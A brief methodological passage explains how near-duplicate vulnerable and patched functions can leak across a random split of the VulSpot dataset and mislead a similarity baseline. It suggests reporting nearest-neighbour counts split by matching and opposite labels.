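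A low baseline score doesn't prove that a split is clean. After a random split of VulSpot, the training function most similar to a vulnerable test function will often be its own repaired version, labeled "not vulnerable". The baseline then gives the wrong answer because of the leak. Researchers can catch this by also reporting how many test functions have a nearest neighbor above the similarity threshold, with separate counts for matching and opposite labels.
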